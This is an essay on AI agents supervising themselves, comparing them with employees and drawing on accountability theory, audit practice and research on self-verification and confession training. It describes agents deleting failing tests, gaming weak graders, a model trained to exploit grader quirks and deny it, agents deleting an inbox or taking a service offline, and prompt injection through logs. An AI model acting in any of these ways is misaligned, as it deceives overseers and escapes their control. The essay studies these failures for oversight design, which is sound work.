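# Can AI agents supervise themselves? Self-monitoring, accountability and the comparison with employees

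## What self-supervision and accountability mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with little or no human direction between steps. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent such as Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, reads files, runs commands and changes code while its user watches, redirects it or, according to Anthropic's *Best practices* for the tool, steps away entirely. The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts is its principal. Self-supervision means an arrangement in which the agent that acts also checks, approves or reports on its action. (Self-supervised learning, a method of training models, is unrelated.)

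Suppose that a company's billing software charges some customers twice when they change their subscription in the middle of a month. An engineer describes the fault to a coding agent and goes home. The agent finds what looks like the faulty code, writes a patch, reads the patch over, judges it sound and merges it into the company's main copy of the software. Then it leaves her a message: the fault is gone and all tests pass. (Tests are small programs that run the software and compare its output with the output it should give.)

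OpenAI already works in a similar way on at least one product. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team there that spent five months building an internal application without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed agents that opened and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed code changes that can be reviewed before merging). From a single prompt, the agent can now reproduce a reported bug, fix it, operate the application to confirm the fix, answer review comments and merge the change. People may review these changes but do not have to. After reviewing its own change, the agent requests reviews from other agents and revises until they have no more objections. Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment in tooling.

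The agent in the billing example does four separate jobs: it acts by writing the patch, checks by rereading it and running the tests, approves by merging it, and keeps a record by writing the closing message. Approving differs from checking because a check yields only an opinion, while approval uses authority and changes what customers pay. The closing message may be all the engineer ever reads. Firms often give these jobs to different people, under a rule auditors call separation of duties.

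Failures in the four jobs have different effects. A bad patch harms nobody if a check catches it before the merge. A false record does harm later, because the engineer closes the ticket and the double charges continue until a customer complains. The agent's message is normally not the only record, since version-control software logs every change to the code. But Lopopolo reports that agents on his project produce the tests, the release tooling, the review comments and the definitions of the dashboards people use to monitor the running software. An organisation can require a human to approve each merge and still have agents supply nearly everything that person looks at before approving it.

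### How independent a check can be

A monitor is whatever judges an action or its record. Several kinds of monitor could judge the billing patch, and they differ in how much they have in common with the agent that wrote it.

A checker shares the most with the agent it checks when it is the same model in the same conversation. A language model produces its answer from its context, which includes its own earlier output. When the engineer asks the agent whether it missed anything, the context already holds its diagnosis of the fault, its reasons for the patch and probably a statement that the job is done. In course slides on working with agents, UT Austin calls agreement the easy continuation at that point. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) gives experimental evidence that models often rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own.

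Using the same model in a fresh context is one step further away. The engineer saves the patch to a file, opens a new session and asks for a list of problems, so the reviewing model sees the patch without the conversation that produced it. According to the UT Austin slides, the new context helps because it contains no earlier approval to stay consistent with, not because it is smarter than the old one. The model is still the same, so if its training left it with a wrong idea of how payment providers handle refunds, the reviewing session has that wrong idea too.

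A different model from the same developer may lack that gap, although the two may well share training data and methods. A model from another developer probably shares less. For this reason, UT Austin teaches two commands, one that sends work done in OpenAI's Codex to Claude for review and one that sends Claude's work to Codex. They are meant to expose blind spots shared by a whole family of models. Whether they succeed depends on how often the two developers' models make errors on the same cases (correlated errors).

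A program such as a test suite cannot be swayed by conversation, and it normally returns the same result each time. But it checks only what its author thought to test, and the author may be the agent. UT Austin describes an agent that receives a report of data leaking between customers' accounts, edits the code, adds a test, runs the suite and declares the fix correct. The fix and the new test come from the same diagnosis. In the billing example, the agent might conclude, wrongly, that customers pay twice because they click the button twice. It would then write a patch and a test for double clicks. Every test would pass, but customers who change their subscription would still pay twice.

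A person shares no training with the model and may know things that appear in no file, such as what the sales team promised a large customer. But a person who reads only the agent's closing message relies on the agent's account about as much as a review in the same conversation does. Independence therefore depends on both what the monitor is and what it sees, so the order given here is only a rough ranking. Tests that the company's engineers wrote years before the fault appeared could easily be a more independent check on the patch than a manager skimming a summary.

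### Capability, reliability and accountability

Capability is what an agent can do, such as repair this sort of billing fault. Reliability is how often it acts or judges correctly, a rate that researchers can measure. The usual benchmark score does not separate the two, because it averages results over many tasks with one attempt at each. It cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks from one that fails a random tenth each time.

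*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability more finely, into four parts borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure is dangerous. Consistency means that repeated runs of the same task turn out alike. Robustness means that performance holds up when a tool breaks, a data format changes or someone rewords the instruction. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, concerns how bad the failures are.

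Their measure of outcome consistency separates reliability from skill. They run each task five times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. An agent that repairs the billing fault on all five attempts scores 1 on that task, and one that succeeds four times scores 0.36. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because its results are perfectly consistent and users can at least learn not to give it that task.

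Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks that require web browsing and file handling, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, with refunds and changed bookings. Accuracy rose over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA.

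Part of the result bears directly on self-supervision because the researchers measured confidence by asking each agent, after it finished, to rate its own chance of having succeeded. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, which means that when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. Their ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures rose on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent can therefore estimate its average success rate accurately and still be little help in identifying which patch needs a second look. The evidence covers only two benchmarks, with a single software set-up for each, so the size of these effects in billing departments is unknown.

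Accountability is a relation between parties, so no test of the agent alone could establish it. The most useful definition here comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) wanted to determine whether the institutions of the European Union answer to anyone, so he needed a definition narrow enough to give a yes or a no. He describes a relationship between an actor, which can be a person or an organisation, and a forum, which might be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A later account, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, divides the relationship into much the same steps and describes this division as usual practice.

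Bovens acknowledges that scholars disagree about whether the last element belongs in the definition. He includes it because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He also holds that transparency is not enough, since an institution can publish everything without anyone in particular examining it. A complete log of the commands the billing agent ran would be transparency in this sense, but accountability would begin only once somebody had the standing to go through the log, demand an explanation for the merge and do something about a bad answer.

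It is less clear what consequences a piece of software could face. Bovens counts fines, disciplinary measures and public embarrassment, which seem to presuppose an actor with something to lose. But he also counts a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decisions, and a reviewer who can refuse the merge has that power over an agent. Self-review fits his definition badly because an agent that judges its own patch is both actor and forum, so nobody else questions it. Bovens mentions in a footnote that one can think of officials as accountable to their own conscience, which is the nearest thing in his scheme to an agent supervising itself, but he leaves conscience out of his main list of forums.

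Each of the three properties can occur without the others:

- The agent might trace an obscure billing fault that had defeated the company's engineers, and then fail on the same fault when someone rewords the ticket. It is capable and unreliable.
- A modest agent might repair rounding errors in invoices, hand everything else back and never get a rounding error wrong. It is reliable within a small range and not very capable.
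- An agent might be both capable and reliable, and merge good patches for years, in a company where nobody has the task of questioning it. It has no accountability, and the lack will show only when a patch goes wrong.
- A new employee might botch the billing patch through inexperience, explain the mistake to a manager and lose the right to merge unsupervised. The employee is accountable, and on this evidence neither capable nor reliable.

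The last case also shows why people accept work from colleagues who make mistakes. How reliable software needs to be depends on who takes responsibility for its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output before it takes effect, but may still be unacceptable working alone.

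### The principal-agent problem

Economists explain why delegated work needs supervision through the principal-agent problem, which Kolt (2026) applies to AI in *Governing AI Agents*. The problem arises because whoever does the work does not want exactly what the principal wants. Hidden information makes this worse before the work starts, since job candidates know more about their own competence than the employer does. Hidden action makes it worse afterwards, since the employer cannot easily tell whether the employee did the job well. All three difficulties appear in the billing example. The engineer cannot be sure beforehand that a general coding agent can handle billing rules, and the closing message does not show her whether the tests exercised the fault. Kolt traces the diverging aims of AI agents largely to incomplete instructions, which lead an agent to achieve what the principal specified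 at the expense of what the principal left out. For example, a patch could end the double charges by no longer charging the affected customers at all. The engineer could guard against this by rereading every line, but then delegation would have saved her little.

Self-supervision is attractive because it hands the monitoring to the party that already has the information. The same party made whatever mistakes the monitoring is supposed to catch. (The vocabulary here is economic and carries no legal claim. As Kolt notes, the leading American restatement of agency law says that a computer program cannot at present be an agent or a principal, and treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.)

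People have drawn three conclusions from this problem. Some hold that no agent should supervise itself, however capable it becomes, and that an independent person or system must check and approve what it does. Others expect that developers can train agents to check their own work and report their errors well enough for principals to rely on them. A third group thinks organisations should treat agents much as firms treat staff, with defined duties, limited permissions, regular review and a superior who answers for the results.

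## The case that no agent should be its own supervisor

Opponents of self-supervision make two arguments, one about error and one about accountability. The arguments usually appear together, but they reach different conclusions and need different evidence.

According to the argument about error, organisations supervise work because whoever does it sometimes judges wrongly or pursues something other than what the organisation wants. An agent that checks its own work uses the same judgement and aims that it used to do the work. If it misunderstood the task, it will probably misunderstand it again when checking. If it pursued the wrong goal, it will count achieving that goal as a success. Its approval is therefore least reliable in the cases that supervision is meant to catch.

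Some invented numbers show how a good average can hide this. Suppose the billing agent writes 100 patches, of which ten are bad. Six contain slips, such as a mistyped name, and four rest on a misunderstanding of how the company charges its customers. On rereading, the agent finds all the slips and none of the misunderstandings. It merges the other 94 patches, 90 of them good, so its approvals are right about 96% of the time. The check helped, since merging everything would have given 90%. But it missed 40% of the bad patches, all of a kind the agent would probably miss again on a second rereading. If training had left the agent aiming at closed tickets instead of correct bills, it might have approved all ten bad patches.

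### Checks that do not repeat the original judgement

Some self-checks do not repeat the judgement behind the work, contrary to what the argument assumes. Someone who has solved an equation can put the answer back in and see whether the two sides agree. Substituting takes different steps from solving, so a slip in one rarely recurs in the other. Similarly, the billing agent can replay last month's subscription changes through the patched software and compare the charges with the price list. Whether they match doesn't depend on how confident the agent was in its diagnosis, so an agent with no other reviewer can still discover that it was wrong.

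The agent still has to choose what to replay, and if it is convinced that customers are clicking twice, it may replay only double clicks. The argument about error therefore still largely applies to the choice of test, and to questions that no test settles, such as whether the company would accept a patch that stops charging the affected customers altogether.

A fixed program can make a decision without relying on the agent's judgement. *A Sign on a Climbable Wall*, Shimo4228's account of building an agent that comments on a social platform, gives an example. The agent's logs contained text from strangers' posts, and a separate coding agent with wide permissions sometimes read those logs, so an instruction hidden in a post could reach the coding agent. The developer first wrote a rule telling the coding agent not to read the logs directly, but realised that a model follows such rules only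 most of the time and might well ignore this one if asked to "check the logs". The developer then replaced the rule with a small script that intercepts each attempt to use a tool and blocks the forbidden ones, whatever the model has concluded. This is one developer's experience, without measurements, and the developer concedes that workarounds remain possible. The script also stays independent only as long as the coding agent has no permission to edit it.

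### The rule against judging one's own case

The rule that nobody should judge their own case appears in a Roman imperial decree of 376. The English judge Edward Coke applied it in Bonham's Case of 1610, holding that the College of Physicians, which had statutory power to punish unlicensed practice, could not judge a dispute to which it was a party. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons for the rule. People can be presumed to act for their own benefit, so they make poor judges of their own disputes. And even if one party were a perfectly fit judge, fairness would require letting the other party judge as well.

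Hobbes's point about fairness holds even when the self-appointed judge gets the answer right. English courts have gone further. In 1968 the Court of Appeal found no evidence of actual bias in a Mr Lannon, who sat on a rent-setting committee while his father was negotiating rent with one of the landlords, but Lord Denning thought it enough that reasonable people might suspect bias. The rule therefore protects confidence in decisions as well as their accuracy, and courts can apply it without measuring how often biased judges err.

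The rule assumes that the judge has an interest in the outcome, so applying it to software takes some care. The billing agent earns no fee for its patch and has no family ties to anyone involved. Its equivalent of an interest is whatever its training rewarded, together with any tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. How strong these influences are is an empirical question that can't be settled by appeal to Roman law.

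Accountants reached a similar rule, called segregation of duties, for more practical reasons. A clerk who could add suppliers, approve invoices and enter payments in the ledger could pay a firm that does not exist, and the books would still balance. If three people hold these jobs, the fraud needs accomplices and an honest mistake has to get past several people. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, includes segregation of duties in its *Federal Internal Control Standards* as one of the control activities that managers should design. A second person catches more mistakes when the two people's oversights are independent. If each independently overlooks one error in a hundred, only one error in ten thousand gets past both. If they always overlook the same errors, one in a hundred still gets through.

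Computer security adopted the idea in the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, including separation of privilege, which it credits to Roger Needham. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one because different holders can keep the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command. The holders may be people, organisations or programs, so the second keyholder can be software, but an agent that can both propose and approve a merge lacks this protection because it holds both keys.

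Saltzer and Schroeder add that their principles are warnings, not absolute rules. A designer should examine any violation carefully, but may decide that it is unimportant. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, goes much further, calling the legal principle that no one should judge their own cause a misleading half-truth. Many American officials do so: legislators set their own salaries and draw their own districts, agencies make rules and then prosecute and decide cases under them, and Supreme Court justices rule on motions asking them to step aside. Sometimes no impartial body exists. Under the courts' "rule of necessity", a judge may hear a case if every available judge has the same disqualifying interest, since otherwise nobody could hear it (Bayer, 2007, *The Rule of Necessity*). In other cases an impartial body is available, but it would cost too much, know too little,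 or weaken the independence or energy of the official it replaced.

Vermeule would therefore ask whether an organisation can avoid self-review at all and, if so, whether avoiding it does more good than harm. These questions are sensible for agents too. A company might reasonably let its agent merge spelling corrections alone but require another reviewer for anything that changes what customers pay. A rule that no agent may approve its own work would be stricter than the one that binds American judges. However, many of the officials Vermeule discusses still have somebody to fear. Legislators who award themselves a large pay rise, for example, must face the voters.

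### Who may keep the record

Vermeule mentions in a note that the older of the two Roman codes containing the rule against self-judging seems to derive it from a ban on testifying for oneself. Recent writing on the security of AI agents raises a similar concern about testimony. *The Unattested Agent*, the first post in a newsletter series by a security executive, points out that companies have always gathered evidence about employees from sources they do not control, such as door badges, cameras and logs of file transfers. By contrast, an AI agent or the platform it runs on often writes the only account of what the agent did.

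The next post in the series, *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest*, turns this into the principle that whoever performs an action should not be the one who vouches for what happened. A record made by the actor is only a claim until someone else turns it into evidence. The post draws parallels with outside auditors and with police evidence, where someone other than the original handler logs who has held it. It also cites flight recorders, which run whatever the pilot does, and drug makers' quality control, which uses instruments separate from the production line.

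*The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest* argues that a central store where nobody can alter logs, which security staff commonly reply they already have, protects a log only after it arrives. If the agent's platform left a command out when it wrote the log, the stored copy will lack it too. Saltzer and Schroeder had a similar worry about records of tampering that a computer stores internally, since a clever attacker can undo them. The newsletter proposes an observer that sits between the agent and its tools, records each action as it happens, and that the agent cannot edit or switch off.

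This seems right for agents that act through a single platform. But the post goes too far when it argues that agents, unlike people, leave no traces across separate systems because they can read a database, write a file and send a message within seconds in one session. Besides the version-control log, there are records of the double charges in the payment provider's books and on customers' bank statements, and the agent need not control either. *The Unattested Agent* makes the more careful claim that an actor cannot be the *sole* authority for what it did. The two incidents that open that post support its argument less than they seem to. An assistant deleted the inbox of a director of AI safety at Meta, and an agent at Amazon reportedly rebuilt a software environment and took a service offline for thirteen hours. The damage was obvious in both cases, and the post reports no false record in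 either. A case in which an agent altered its own log would have been better evidence.

### Why capability does not give accountability

Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum separate from the actor, whereas capability is a property of the agent alone. Repairing twice as many billing faults as its predecessor does not give a model anyone who can question it, or any consequences for bad answers. However capable an agent becomes, its accountability has to come from arrangements that people make around it. Shimo4228 makes the same point in an engineer's terms, arguing that large organisations have spent centuries refining how they distribute accountability, while most builders of agents ask only whether the thing works and is smart.

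The conclusion follows directly from the definition, which limits its use. An agent whose self-checks caught every fault would be as unaccountable as one whose self-checks were worthless. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that self-checks are unreliable, and people who use it that way confuse reliability with accountability. It does establish that if a company wants somebody to answer for a merge, a better model cannot replace a reviewer with the authority to refuse it.

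Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, doubt that an agent could ever answer for its own actions. They start from what philosophers call the responsibility gap. When a learning machine does harm that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, it seems unfair to blame anyone. The usual explanation is that people lack knowledge of the machine's behaviour and control over it. Vallor and Vierkant reply that people often lack both when it comes to their own behaviour, yet still hold one another responsible. Hunger, fatigue and unnoticed prejudice can sway decisions (they grant that researchers dispute some of the experiments), and people asked for their reasons often make some up.

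Vallor and Vierkant take the view that holding people responsible is justified by its effect on future conduct. An injured person's resentment shames whoever caused the injury, and this makes people more careful. The process requires both sides to be vulnerable. A patient's health depends on the clinician, while the clinician's reputation, livelihood and self-respect depend partly on how the patient and others respond to a mistake. Software feels no shame and has no livelihood, so resenting it does not make it more careful.

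They compare three versions of the same medical error, a wrong diagnosis that leaves a patient permanently disabled:

- A clinician makes the diagnosis and afterwards cannot say why she got it wrong. She is still the person who must answer to the patient.
- An automated system makes the diagnosis from results that the patient has uploaded. A medical professional checks samples of the system's output from time to time, as one member of a team of engineers and data scientists who have never met the patient. It is unclear which of them, if any, has to answer.
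- An automated system makes the diagnosis, but the medical professional who uses it also invented it, built it and is the only person to deploy it. She may have no idea why it failed, and she is plainly the person who must answer.

The three versions differ in whether an identifiable person is exposed to the patient's response. Ignorance cannot be the difference, because nobody can explain the error in any of them. I think this is a good argument for making a named person responsible for each agent. It is a weaker argument against self-checking, because the inventor in the last version closes the gap without any change to the machine or to how anyone checks its output.

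Vallor and Vierkant themselves say that the gap is not unique to AI. Large organisations create it when they divide a decision among so many people that nobody answers for the whole, and an airline desk clerk may face a stranded passenger's anger with no power to rebook the flight. They do not claim a full solution. They also focus mainly on moral responsibility, which requires more than Bovens does, since a forum can block a decision whether or not the actor feels shame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* makes a related distinction between gaps in blame and gaps in accountability.

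*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists several philosophers who deny or doubt that responsibility gaps exist. It also reports Christian List's suggestion that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do. If List is right, or if proposals to make AI systems subject to sanctions succeed, an agent could in principle become the accountable party, but it would still need somebody else to be accountable to.

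### Whether reliability would be enough

A sceptic might say that accountability doesn't matter if an agent is reliable enough. Nobody holds a pocket calculator to account, and an engineer who knew that her agent's self-checks missed only one bad patch in a million would have little reason to pay for a reviewer. The philosopher Dane Leigh Gogoshin has defended a moral version of this view, arguing that a machine is a responsible agent if it can reliably follow moral norms. Vallor and Vierkant reject it because responsibility practices aim to develop agents who understand moral reasons, and a machine that reliably imitates good behaviour doesn't understand them. They may be right, but a company that only wants correct invoices can reasonably reply that it doesn't need its agent to understand moral reasons.

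The engineer needs to know how often the agent's checks miss a bad patch, and she cannot learn this from the agent. If the agent says that its checks miss one bad patch in a million, that is one more self-report, so somebody else has to count the failures. Suppose an inspector examines 300 randomly chosen merges and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of all merges were bad, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. To support a rate of one in a million in the same way, the inspector would need about three million clean merges. The result also covers only the model version and the kinds of patch sampled, and it assumes that the inspector would have recognised a bad patch.

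Ann Skeet, an ethicist quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?*, expects responsibility for the failures of AI systems to fall on an individual and that person's employer. This is only a prediction, but a company that plans on the opposite is taking a considerable risk.

These replies leave room for some self-supervision. They require a separate party to measure the agent's reliability and answer for its failures, but that party need not approve every patch. Inspectors test a shopkeeper's scales, but the shopkeeper weighs the potatoes alone between visits. Similarly, an agent whose self-checks have done well under outside inspection could merge routine changes alone, as long as someone keeps sampling them. I think the case against self-supervision establishes at most that, when an agent checks its own work, its word should not be the only evidence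 that the checking works.

### Who checks the checker?

The inspector can also be careless or corrupt, and so can whoever inspects her. If every supervisor needs a separate supervisor, the chain never ends. Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem when he received the Nobel prize in economics for helping to found mechanism design, the study of how to design rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) begins with the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over wives because nobody could trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Glaucon says it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

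In the lecture, Hurwicz disagrees with people who think a Nash equilibrium enforces itself. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own move, but the definition considers only moves that the rules permit, and real players can also cheat. He calls the game with the illegal moves included the "true game", and counts the rules as successfully enforced only if illegal moves are less attractive in it than legal ones. The same problem arises with software. Suppose a company forbids its agent to merge until all tests pass. Among the permitted moves, the agent can do no better than repair the fault. But if it can also delete a failing test, the company has to make that move unattractive or, better, impossible.

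Hurwicz grants that an endless series of guards would make enforcement hopeless, and then observes that people do in fact enforce many rules tolerably well. He offers several ways in which the series can stop:

- A physical device may need no guard. His example is a car park with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit.
- Some people sincerely support the rules and have the power or standing to restrain others. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" and thinks they are rare but real, among judges for instance.
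- Voters can remove officials who fail to control corrupt subordinates. The voters are at the top of the series and also live under the protection of the guards at the bottom, so they have a reason to care.
- Three guards can watch one another in a circle, provided that watching really does produce honest behaviour.
- Self-interest may be enough. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials with careers to advance set a trap and prosecuted them.

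The lecture does not deal with AI, and these answers apply to agents unevenly. Devices carry over best because a permission system that blocks a merge does not depend on good intentions, although someone must configure it and keep the agent from changing the configuration. The counterparts of the voters are the people who suffer from bad work and can do something about it. A customer who has paid twice has good reason to complain, and can take her business elsewhere without understanding the code. But she finds out late, and no outsider will ever notice some of the agents' mistakes.

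The circle is more doubtful. Three agents could easily review one another's patches, but this works only if they can catch one another's mistakes, and agents running on the same model may share the misunderstanding that caused them. Self-interest is the weakest solution for now, because it assumes guards with careers, reputations or liberty to lose, and Vallor and Vierkant say software lacks something close to this.

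That leaves the intervenors, whose own preferences rule out misconduct. Hurwicz remarks that Glaucon's confidence amounted to assuming that all guardians are intervenors. Developers who train agents to admit their own mistakes are trying to make that assumption true of software.

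## The case that agents can be trained to check and report on themselves

Some developers treat self-supervision as a skill they can train, like writing code. Checking work often takes less ability than producing it, so an agent that can write a billing patch should find it easier to judge one. The agent already has information that a supervisor would have to reconstruct, such as which files it opened, which tests it skipped and why it preferred one repair to another. A self-check costs little and takes seconds, while an engineer may not review the work until morning. Developers can also reward honest reports many thousands of times before an agent starts work, whereas an employer can do little to change an employee's character.

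The argument about error assumes that an agent checks its work with the same judgement and aims it used to do the work. Training might give the agent different judgement and aims when it checks, if developers reward the check for accuracy and the work for something else.

### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Researchers call this difference a generation-verification gap. A model with this gap judges answers better than it writes them, so it can improve by learning from its own judgements.

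Often the gap exists for only one of the possible verdicts. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to say whether a Python function is correct. If the model reports a bug, it can supply an input on which the function fails, and a single run confirms the claim. If it reports that the function is correct, tests can't confirm that, because they cover only some inputs. Similarly, even a thousand correct invoices wouldn't prove that the billing agent's patch works, though one customer who still pays twice would prove that it doesn't. Approving a merge requires the verdict that is harder to verify.

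In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found a partial way round this for mathematical proofs. Their method relies on the fact that reviewing an objection is easier than finding one. If a checker claims that the third line of a proof divides by zero, a second checker only has to look at that line. When many searches turn up no objection that survives review, the proof is probably valid, though this is never certain.

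### Teaching a model to mark its own proofs

Developers had mostly trained models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. Many proofs have no final answer to check, and this reward also encourages bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. According to Shao and colleagues, the resulting models often declare obviously flawed proofs valid.

The researchers first trained a verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a proof with minor gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. The verifier read a proof, listed its faults and gave its own score, *s*′. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* is the mathematicians' score.

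This left a loophole, since the verifier could give a bad proof the right low score while citing faults that did not exist. The mathematicians therefore graded the verifier's criticisms as well, and the researchers used those grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the cited faults are real and justify the score. Once the verifier's reward also depended on the meta-verifier's rating, the average quality of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced those quality figures, so they are not fully independent.

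Next came the generator, the model that writes the proofs. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They then trained it with a reward that covered both parts of the response:

*R* = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score that the generator gives itself, and *m* is the mark for its written self-assessment. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. If the proof is worthless, a generator that gives itself full marks earns 0, while one that reports the failure and explains it correctly earns 0.24. If the proof has a minor gap, an honest assessment earns 0.62 and a claim of perfection earns at most 0.50. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. For any given proof, an honest assessment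 therefore earns more than a bluff, but the generator earns the most by finding its faults in time to fix them.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs. A single model wrote and checked all the proofs, using a great deal of computing. It started each problem with 64 candidate proofs, checked each of them 64 times, and revised for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks.

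The model's failures are more relevant to self-supervision than its medals. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof, so someone with only its self-assessments would mostly have known which proofs to distrust.

The method started with mathematicians' scores, but in the last two rounds of training the team replaced them with votes among many runs of the verifier and meta-verifier. In spot checks, the votes agreed well with expert judgement. *FABSVer* (2026) describes an approach that needs no mathematicians but works only on problems with a known answer. The model solves a problem and is then given its solution back to verify. A simple program uses the known answer to reward both the solution and the verdict.

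*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) keeps the meta-verifier and makes the final check stricter. Its verifier examines each proof eight times, and a single rejection is enough to fail the proof. If each examination had a 30% chance of noticing a subtle flaw, and the eight were independent, at least one would notice it 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). However, eight independent examinations that each wrongly faulted a good proof 5% of the time would together reject about a third of good proofs. In practice, this system beat GPT-5.5, a much more general model from OpenAI, at judging proofs it had not seen in training. But eight runs of one model are not fully independent, and all eight will miss a flaw that the model cannot recognise.

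### Confessions

Proofs are right or wrong on the page. An agent can also break a rule while producing something that looks fine, for example by deleting a test that its patch failed. In December 2025 Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for getting a model to report such behaviour, which they call confession. They tried it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. A training episode runs as follows:

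1. The model carries out a task as usual.
2. A new prompt asks it for a report. The report lists every instruction and objective that applied, including implicit ones, states how well the answer complied with each, and notes anything ambiguous.
3. A separate model judges whether the report is accurate and complete.
4. The model's reward for the report depends only on that judgement. Nothing in the report can lower the reward for the original answer.

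According to *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* in the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, such episodes made up a quarter of the training and used different examples from the ordinary episodes.

Ordinary training can give a model a reason to hide misbehaviour. If an agent deletes a failing test and says so in its closing message, the grader will mark it down, so training favours agents that delete the test and keep quiet. When a confession is rewarded separately, admitting the deletion carries no penalty, and leaving it out may lower the score. The OpenAI researchers, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, compare the confession to an anonymous tip line, except that a model can collect the reward for turning itself in and still keep whatever it gained by misbehaving.

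One of their experiments is a good test of this reasoning. According to Quartz, the researchers deliberately used a grader that was easy to fool. The model learned to exploit it, and its answers scored higher while becoming less accurate. Over the same period, the separate reward for confessions made the model more explicit about its cheating.

The wider results come from 12 tests of matters such as following instructions, resisting attempts to make the model break its rules, and completing an impossible task (writing a script that takes essentially no time to run). On 11 of the 12, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. Five of the tests concerned hallucination, meaning that a model states invented facts:

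| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The percentages are shares of all responses and add up to 95.3%, so about one response in twenty is missing from the breakdown. Confessions missed about 7% of the responses that contained a hallucination (2.9% out of 42.1%). Roughly a fifth of the confessions were false alarms.

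Quartz also reports an overall figure from OpenAI, that the model fails to confess about 4.4% of the time when it breaks the rules. As worded, this is a share of violations, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. The model failed to confess about 7% of its hallucinations and, on one of the 12 tests, more than half of its violations. If all the tests counted equally, that test alone would bring the average above 4%. The 4.4% is more likely a share of all runs, including those where the model broke no rules. The miss rate among violations would then be higher.

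The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that a model will not confess to something it doesn't know is wrong. The ML Safety Newsletter reports that every missed confession the researchers observed came from confusion, not deliberate concealment. This is reassuring about the model's motives, but much less so for the engineer with the billing fault. An agent that has misunderstood how the company charges its customers will sincerely report that the patch works, and separating the rewards does not prevent this.

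Confessions also stop working if developers punish models for what they confess. The ML Safety Newsletter points out that this would reward both models that behave and say so and models that misbehave and hide it. Developers can still use confessions to find and fix whatever made cheating possible, such as an agent having permission to delete a test. OpenAI calls the work an early proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

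### Whether an agent knows what it did

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tested whether a model can draw on knowledge of its own conduct that an outsider lacks. They used a version of Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks of an imaginary grader and to deny doing so when asked. For example, the grader supposedly liked answers that gave the populations of countries in brackets, whether or not they were relevant. Since the quirks are fictional, a reader who sees such an answer has no particular reason to suspect anything.

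Dietz and colleagues added a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers. When the weights are switched on afterwards, the model reviews its answer as a second "honest persona". Confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers, so it could in principle make the answers worse. With separate weights, designers can make the reviewer as suspicious as they like without affecting the answers.

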